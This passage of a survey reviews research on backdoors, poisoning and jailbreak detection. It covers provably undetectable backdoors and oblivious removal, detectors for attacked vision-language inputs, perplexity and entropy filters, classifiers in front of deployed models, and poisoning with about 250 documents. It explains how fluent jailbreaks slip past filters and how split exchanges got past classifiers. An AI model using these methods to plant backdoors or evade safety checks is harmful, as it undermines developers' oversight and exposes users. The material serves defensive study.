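| ResNet18, erythroblast to basophil (blood cells) | 49 | 90 | 54 | 55 |
| ResNet18, lymphocytes to debris (tissue) | 27 | 88 | 35 | 68 |
| Vision Transformer, automobile to truck | 91 | 95 | 95 | 93 |

In the last row, the trigger fooled a clean network almost as often as it fooled the backdoored one, so it was mostly an ordinary adversarial example. In the two middle rows, clipping removed most of what the backdoor had added, although Eggen and colleagues write that no defence neutralised the attack without making the model unusable. Neural Cleanse missed the backdoor in all 16 combinations, but it ordinarily looks for a trigger that works on every class, and each of these backdoors was built to redirect one source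 class.

In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) prove, assuming sparse PCA is computationally hard, that no efficient inspector can tell their backdoored network from the original network with random noise added to some of its weights. Eggen and colleagues object that this is the wrong comparison, because noisy weights of this kind do not arise naturally. Choudhary and colleagues reply in effect that the noisy network behaves like the original, so a sound detector should not flag it, and a detector that passes it must also pass the backdoored network. This reply works only if false alarms on noisy networks matter. If honest suppliers rarely add such noise, a platform that could recognise it might lose little by rejecting every network that has it. An inspector with a copy of the original weights could also compare them with the weights of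 the supplied network.

The backdoored networks were 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points less accurate on clean images than the originals. If the noise caused the larger losses, the noisy network does not behave like the original. If the backdoor caused them, measuring accuracy on about a thousand labelled images could help an inspector tell backdoored networks from clean ones. The theorem can still hold for much larger networks, since it describes what happens as the size grows. In the tests, three existing detectors had an average advantage of 0.12, equivalent to flagging 17% of backdoored networks and 5% of clean ones.

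### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Choudhary and colleagues conclude that defenders should look for ways to neutralise backdoors without detecting them. The obvious ways have no general guarantee. Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that a trainer can rewrite any network so that it computes the same function but gradient descent leaves it unchanged, so further training may do nothing. A client who tried to fine-tune such a network would notice that it hadn't changed. They also analysed averaging the model's outputs over noisy copies of each input. This cancels triggers much smaller than the noise, but an attacker who knows the noise level can use a larger trigger.

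In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) found a method that provably works under certain conditions. They compare it to washing one's hands, which removes germs whether or not anyone can see them. The method uses random self-reducibility, a property of some problems that lets one work out the answer for a particular input from the answers for random ones. A backdoored model has to be accurate on most inputs, or nobody would use it, but the attacker may have changed its answer for the input of interest, x*. The client therefore asks about random inputs instead and works out the answer for x* from the results.

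Suppose that the true label is a linear function of two numbers, h(x) = 3x₁ + 2x₂ + 1, and that x* = (2, 1). The correct answer is 9, but the backdoor makes the model output 0. The client picks a random point x, and then another point x′ on the straight line that runs from x* through x. If these are (4, 2) and (8, 4), the model correctly gives 17 and 33. Since x′ is three times as far from x* as x is, following the line back to x* gives

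(3 × 17 − 33) / 2 = 9.

The client must choose the points so that each one, taken alone, is equally likely to be anywhere in the set of possible inputs. Picking x′ uniformly at random along the line would not achieve this. In a 100-dimensional ball, for example, only 2⁻¹⁰⁰ of the volume lies within half the radius of the center, so x′ must usually be near the edge.

If the client chooses the queries correctly, the attacker cannot steer them towards inputs the model gets wrong. If the model is wrong on 5% of inputs, at most 10% of pairs include a wrong answer. The client repeats the calculation with new pairs and takes the median. With 25 independent pairs, the chance that more than half include a wrong answer is less than one in a million.

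This process amplifies small errors. If the model's answers in the example were each off by 0.1, at 17.1 and 32.9, the result would be 9.2, which is off by 0.2. With n input values, the error can grow in proportion to n, because random points in many dimensions tend to be far from x* relative to the distance between them.

The guarantees depend on the true labelling function, which the attacker does not control. Goldwasser and colleagues proved them for three kinds:

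- Functions close to linear, with inputs spread evenly over a bounded convex region. To get within δ of the right answer on every input, the client needs a model that is within δ/(20n) on most inputs. For 100 input values and a tolerance of 1, that is 0.0005. The method needs no labelled examples, and the number of queries does not depend on n.
- Functions close to a polynomial of degree d, with the same condition on the inputs. The client queries d + 1 points on each line, and errors can grow by a factor on the order of (nd²)ᵈ.
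- Functions close to "Fourier-heavy" ones, with inputs that are evenly distributed strings of +1s and −1s. Any function of such strings is a weighted sum of products of their entries, and a Fourier-heavy function has no weights that are small but not zero. Shallow decision trees are an example. Here the client uses some labelled examples and gets a complete clean model.

The client can check that the suspect model is accurate enough by testing it on random labelled examples, but generally has to assume that the true function has the required form. Some such assumption is unavoidable, because if the labels follow no pattern, querying the suspect model reveals no more than the same number of labelled examples would, and the client might as well train a new model. The theorems do not yet cover the image classifier in the earlier example, because photographs are not evenly spread over the possible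 pixel values and nobody has shown that "truck" is close to a linear function or a low-degree polynomial of the pixels.

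## Detection in language models and vision–language models

Most questions put to a language model have many acceptable answers, so an attack can't be defined simply as an input that gets the wrong class. The usual attack is a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get an answer the model would normally refuse to give. It succeeds if the answer is harmful, but harm is a matter of degree. In one set of tests described below, an answer counted as harmful if its score for detail was at least half that of an answer from a model without safeguards. Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, count a prompt as an attack even if it fails, because they want to find malicious users before they succeed.

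Text also changes in discrete steps, because a model reads it as tokens (words or pieces of words). An attacker can swap one token for another but cannot shift it by a small amount such as 0.007. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) estimate that searching for such swaps takes 100,000 to a million times as much computation as attacking an image. They see little point in a perturbation budget for text, since nobody checks prompts by eye, and propose limiting the attacker's computing time instead. Tramèr's theorem does not apply directly to jailbreaks, because it needs a correct class for each input and a distance between inputs.

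Vision–language models take pictures as well as text, which lets attackers make small changes to pixels again.

### Distances between embeddings

*GeoDetect* (Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applied older geometric scores to models that match pictures with captions by representing both as vectors (embeddings). It tested two versions of CLIP and two models, ALBEF and TCL, that also fuse a picture and its text into one embedding.

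GeoDetect compares a picture's embedding z with a random batch of clean ones. The simplest of its four scores is the average distance to the ten nearest,

s(x) = (1/10) Σ ‖z − zⱼ‖, summing over j = 1, …, 10.

The others are local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), Mahalanobis distance and kernel density. All four require model access because the defender must read the embeddings and, for LID, activations from inner layers. LID also needs attack access to fit its logistic regression. A defender could set the thresholds for the other three from clean pictures alone, although Hasanebrahimi and colleagues used both clean and attacked ones.

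Their theorem is that if an attack pushes an embedding far enough off the surface near which clean embeddings lie, the attacked embedding is farther on average from random clean embeddings than a clean one is. Distance from the surface alone does not guarantee this. If clean embeddings are spread widely along the surface, a point just above its centre can be closer to most of them than a clean point at its edge is.

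The experiments include such failures. The table shows the percentage of clean ImageNet pictures that each score wrongly rejected on ALBEF while catching 95% of attacked ones. The attacks could change each pixel by up to 8/255, and the joint attack also changed one token of text.

| Score | Attack on the picture's embedding | Attack on the fused embedding | Joint attack on picture and text |
|---|---|---|---|
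| LID | 29.4 | 67.7 | 20.1 |
| Ten nearest neighbours | 7.2 | 93.6 | 7.3 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.2 | 64.8 | 0.3 |
| Kernel density | 16.9 | 81.8 | 18.1 |

At 95% detection, random guessing would wrongly reject 95% of clean pictures, so the nearest-neighbour score was almost useless against attacks on the fused embedding. In a test of matching Flickr photographs to captions on TCL, its AUC against these attacks was 0.33, meaning that attacked pictures tended to lie closer to clean ones than other clean pictures did. On the convolutional version of CLIP, which has no fused embedding, the same score wrongly rejected less than 2% of clean ImageNet pictures at 95% detection.

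Hasanebrahimi and colleagues also tested attackers who knew the score and tried to lower it. The nearest-neighbour score was not robust to these attacks, although they describe GeoDetect as robust. That score's AUC on the Flickr photographs fell from at least 0.96 to between 0.51 and 0.68 when the attack targeted the picture's embedding. LID mostly did better, with AUCs of 0.72 to 0.84 on three models, but its AUC was only 0.32 on the fourth. In a few cases the informed attack was easier to detect than the ordinary one. An informed attacker can still use the ordinary attack, so in those cases the search for a better attack probably failed.

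### Features linked to attacks

SAEgis, the detector in *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026), protects a model that describes pictures in words. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations from a long list of features while using only a few at a time. Here the list has 32,768 features, of which 64 may be active at once. The defender proceeds as follows:

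1. Train the autoencoder on the model's activations for 500,000 ordinary samples.
2. Run 800 clean and 100 attacked pictures through the model. The model divides each picture into pieces, called image tokens. Score each feature by its highest activation multiplied by log(1 + the number of image tokens on which it is active).
3. Keep the 256 features whose average score rises most under attack.
4. For a new picture, count how many of the 256 are active on an average image token. Reject the picture if the count is above a threshold that 2% of held-back clean pictures exceed.

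This method requires model access and some attack access, although ten attacked pictures were enough for an F1 score of about 80%. The best version averages the counts from three layers. The table gives its results for three attacks that change the model's description of a picture. Each cell shows the percentage of attacked pictures caught and the percentage of clean ones wrongly rejected, both calculated from the published precision and recall. NIPS17 and LLaVA contain everyday pictures.

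| Features and threshold from | Tested on | SSA-CWA | M-Attack | FOA-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIPS17 | NIPS17 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 1 | 100 / 1 |
| NIPS17 | Medical | 93 / 1 | 90 / 1 | 92 / 1 |
| LLaVA | Medical | 97 / 13 | 91 / 3 | 93 / 2 |
| Medical | Medical | 92 / 2 | 91 / 5 | 92 / 5 |
| Medical | NIPS17 | 100 / 3 | 100 / 19 | 100 / 22 |
| Medical | LLaVA | 100 / 2 | 99 / 10 | 99 / 16 |

When the calibration and test images were of the same kind, the false-alarm rate was about 2% or less for everyday images but reached 5% for medical ones. It rose as high as 22% when a detector calibrated on medical images was tested on everyday ones. The threshold was set using only 100 clean images, so two or three unusual ones could shift it. A simpler method, which compared activations with the averages for clean and attacked images, did much worse. When calibrated on medical images, it rejected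 about 95% of clean LLaVA images in the tests with the two newer attacks.

Changing the attack hurt detection less. With features chosen using the 2023 attack SSA-CWA, SAEgis caught 90% to 99% of images from the two 2025 attacks and wrongly rejected at most 2% of clean ones. It needed all three layers to do this, since the layer that feeds the language model caught only 28% to 58% by itself. The simpler method did about as well in this test. The SAEgis paper reports no test against an informed attacker.

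### Perplexity filters

For text, an early clean-data detector used perplexity, which measures how badly a language model predicts a passage. If the passage has t tokens,

PPL(x) = exp[ −(1/t) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) ], summing over i = 1, …, t.

Suppose the model gives the four tokens of a short prompt probabilities of 0.5, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.25. The perplexity is 4.5, as if the model had been choosing among four or five equally likely tokens each time. If the last token had a probability of 0.00001 instead, the perplexity would be 56. Adding 36 tokens in front, each with a probability of 0.2, would lower it to 6.4. A filter can avoid this dilution by scoring short windows of the text separately.

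Perplexity measures how unusual a text is, regardless of its meaning. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) reports that under GPT-2, an older language model, "This film is good" has a perplexity of 137, "This film is bad" has 237, and "This film is goodd" has 1,045.

The perplexity filter suited the first automated jailbreaks. Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), published by Andy Zou and colleagues in 2023, adds a string of tokens to a request and changes them until the model complies. The string usually looks like gibberish, so its perplexity is high. Jain and colleagues set the threshold at the highest perplexity among harmful requests without such a string, so they needed token probabilities but no attack examples. When the filter checked ten tokens at a time, it caught every GCG prompt on five models, but it also rejected about 9% of ordinary instructions,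 compared with 6% when it checked the whole prompt at once.

Alon and Kamfonas found that code, mathematics, misspellings and languages other than English raised the perplexity of ordinary prompts, especially short ones. They trained a small classifier on perplexity and length, which made it a known-attack detector. It caught 355 of 359 GCG prompts, and the published scores imply only about one false alarm among 26,000 ordinary prompts. The attack had produced about 20 versions of each request, so the test set probably included close variants of the training prompts. The classifier caught none of the 23 human-written jailbreaks, which had perplexity as low as that of normal text.

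When Jain and colleagues also optimized the attack for low perplexity, only 20% of prompts passed the windowed filter, and by then the added string no longer helped the attack. They warned that better search methods might change this. Later attacks choose tokens for readability as well as effect, and readable text has low perplexity. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), which studies attacks hidden in emails that the model retrieves, similarly reports that a perplexity filter worked extremely well on an attack that produces unreadable text but poorly on one that produces readable text.

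### Adding up small surprises

To exclude easy cases, Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026), in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, collected 1,012 prompts from five attacks, several of them fluent, and chose 1,012 ordinary prompts with perplexities similar to those of three fluent attacks. A filter based on the perplexity of the whole prompt had an AUC of 0.46 to 0.51 on six models. Matching the perplexities makes a result near 0.5 almost inevitable, but the test shows how well the filter works once attackers have removed the difference in perplexity.

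Their own detector watches for a lasting change partway through the prompt. At each token, it computes the entropy of the model's prediction for the next one. It subtracts the median entropy over the system prompt, the operator's fixed instructions, and divides by a robust measure of spread to get Zₜ. It then keeps a running total,

Wₜ = max(0, Wₜ₋₁ + Zₜ),

and raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold h. If the values of Z are 0.5, −1.0, 0.2, 1.5, 1.2 and 1.8, the totals are 0.5, 0, 0.2, 1.7, 2.9 and 4.7. With h = 4, the alarm comes at the sixth token, and the last zero puts the start of the change at the third.

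On LLaMA-2-7B, an open-weight model, the detector's AUC was 0.88, compared with 0.77 for the best windowed perplexity filter. The published figures imply that, at the threshold with the best F1 score, the detector caught about 85% of attacks but also wrongly flagged about 22% of ordinary prompts, compared with about 42% for the windowed filter at a similar detection rate. Adding up each token's surprise, the quantity used to calculate perplexity, worked even better than adding up entropy, with an AUC of 0.92, so the gain came mainly from using a running total.

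The detector needs token probabilities but not the model's weights. Alshaalan and Rodrigues used attack examples to set its threshold, and they acknowledge that an attacker could try to keep the entropy steady. They suggest using the detector to choose which prompts to send to a check that needs more compute, such as LLaMA Guard, a language model that Meta fine-tuned to recognise unsafe content. On a stream of 17,297 prompts, 4% of them attacks, the first version of LLaMA Guard caught 85% of attacks at a false positive rate of about 1.1%. Screening the prompts with the detector first cut calls to LLaMA Guard by up to 42% without lowering the F1 score.

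### Classifiers in front of deployed models

The large AI laboratories now rely on classifiers trained to recognise harmful exchanges and known kinds of jailbreak. Anthropic's first version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), used one classifier for prompts and another for answers. It led to about 19 more refusals in 5,000 real conversations, an increase of 0.38 percentage points, and added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model. Testers got past it with exchanges in which the prompt and the answer each looked harmless on their own.

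Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, therefore judged each answer together with its prompt. They trained on synthetic exchanges about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Their final system has two stages. The first is a linear probe, which multiplies the protected model's own activations by learned weights and adds them up at every token:

p(harmful) = σ(w · aₜ + b).

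Here aₜ contains the activations from all layers, w and b are learned, and σ turns the sum into a probability. Averaging over neighbouring tokens keeps one odd token from triggering a detection. The probe adds almost no computation because the model has already computed the activations, but it requires model access. It passed about 5.5% of exchanges to a separate language model, and a weighted average of the two scores decided the outcome.

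Testers tried to find one strategy that would get answers to eight dangerous questions. A strategy counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it worked on more than five of the questions. The table compares four systems.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Refusals on real traffic | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
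| One classifier for the whole exchange | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Probe, then a classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The final system clearly costs less, but whether it is more robust is less certain. At the first system's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. Comparing the final refusal rate of 0.05% with the original 0.38% also exaggerates the progress, because the rebuilt older system refused only 0.073% and the two intermediate systems refused less than the final one. Still, 0.05% is far below the false positive rates of most detectors described so far. At that rate, the system would refuse 500 of every million exchanges. If one exchange in 10,000 were an attack and the system caught them all, one refusal in five would be justified.

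The testers knew that they faced a safeguard and could query it but did not have its weights, so they were only partly informed attackers. None got sufficiently detailed answers to all eight questions from the final system. Experts with automated tools and a great deal of effort found universal jailbreaks for the third system.

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind studied probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They found that existing designs did not generalize from short inputs to long ones. New designs handled long inputs, but the probes also needed varied training data to handle other changes, such as conversations with several turns. These findings informed the probes that Google deployed in Gemini.

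### A near-constant number of poisoned documents

*AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026) groups jailbreaks with poisoning because both use data to make a model misbehave, though only poisoning leaves evidence in the training data.

Language models learn from huge amounts of public web text, some of which an attacker can edit. Researchers had usually assumed that the attacker controls a fixed share of the training text, such as 0.1%, which is an implausible amount for a large model. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, instead tested a fixed number of poisoned documents. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on roughly 20 tokens per parameter. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger, then gibberish, to teach the model to produce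 gibberish after the trigger.

The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The models learned the backdoor at similar points in training, after seeing similar numbers of poisoned documents.

The pattern held for other backdoors. One made a model switch from English to German, and another, planted during fine-tuning, made a model comply with harmful requests. In the fine-tuning experiments, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors from pretraining survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant. Their largest model was also much smaller than today's leading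 ones.

### What a fixed count does to data screening

If every document were as long as the average poisoned one, 1,680 tokens, the largest training set would contain about 155 million documents. A person who read 1,000 of them at random would have a 0.16% chance of seeing any of the 250 poisoned ones. In the earlier example with 50,000 pictures, a person who checked 1,000 at random had a chance of over 99% of seeing a poisoned one.

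Methods that assume a certain share of the data is poisoned do no better. The guarantee for Spectral Signatures requires the clean and poisoned means to be about 11 standard deviations apart when 5% of the data is poisoned, and about 1,900 apart when 250 documents in 155 million are. If a defender assumed a count of 250, the method would remove the 375 highest-scoring documents. It would remove no poison if just one clean document in 100,000 scored higher than the poisoned ones, because about 1,500 clean documents would then rank first. Anti-Backdoor Learning would set aside 1% of the data, or about 1.5 million documents, of which at least 99.98% would be clean.

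A filter that judges each document separately does not depend on the share of documents that are poisoned. Suppose it catches 60% of poisoned documents and wrongly removes 0.1% of clean ones. It would leave 100 of the 250 poisoned documents, too few for the attack to work in these experiments, and the loss of 155,000 clean documents would hardly matter. But an attacker who expected this filter could plant 625 documents and still have 250 left.

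A windowed perplexity filter would probably catch the poisoned documents that end in gibberish, but a switch to fluent German would have normal perplexity under a model trained on German. Souly and colleagues also cite work by Wassim Bouaziz and colleagues, who taught a model secret responses to prompts that never appeared in its training data, so searching the data for the trigger cannot find this kind of backdoor.

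A defender who has the finished model's weights can also search it for the trigger. Souly and colleagues used a single string to trigger gibberish, and triggers of this kind were among the easier ones to reconstruct in Kaneko's experiments.
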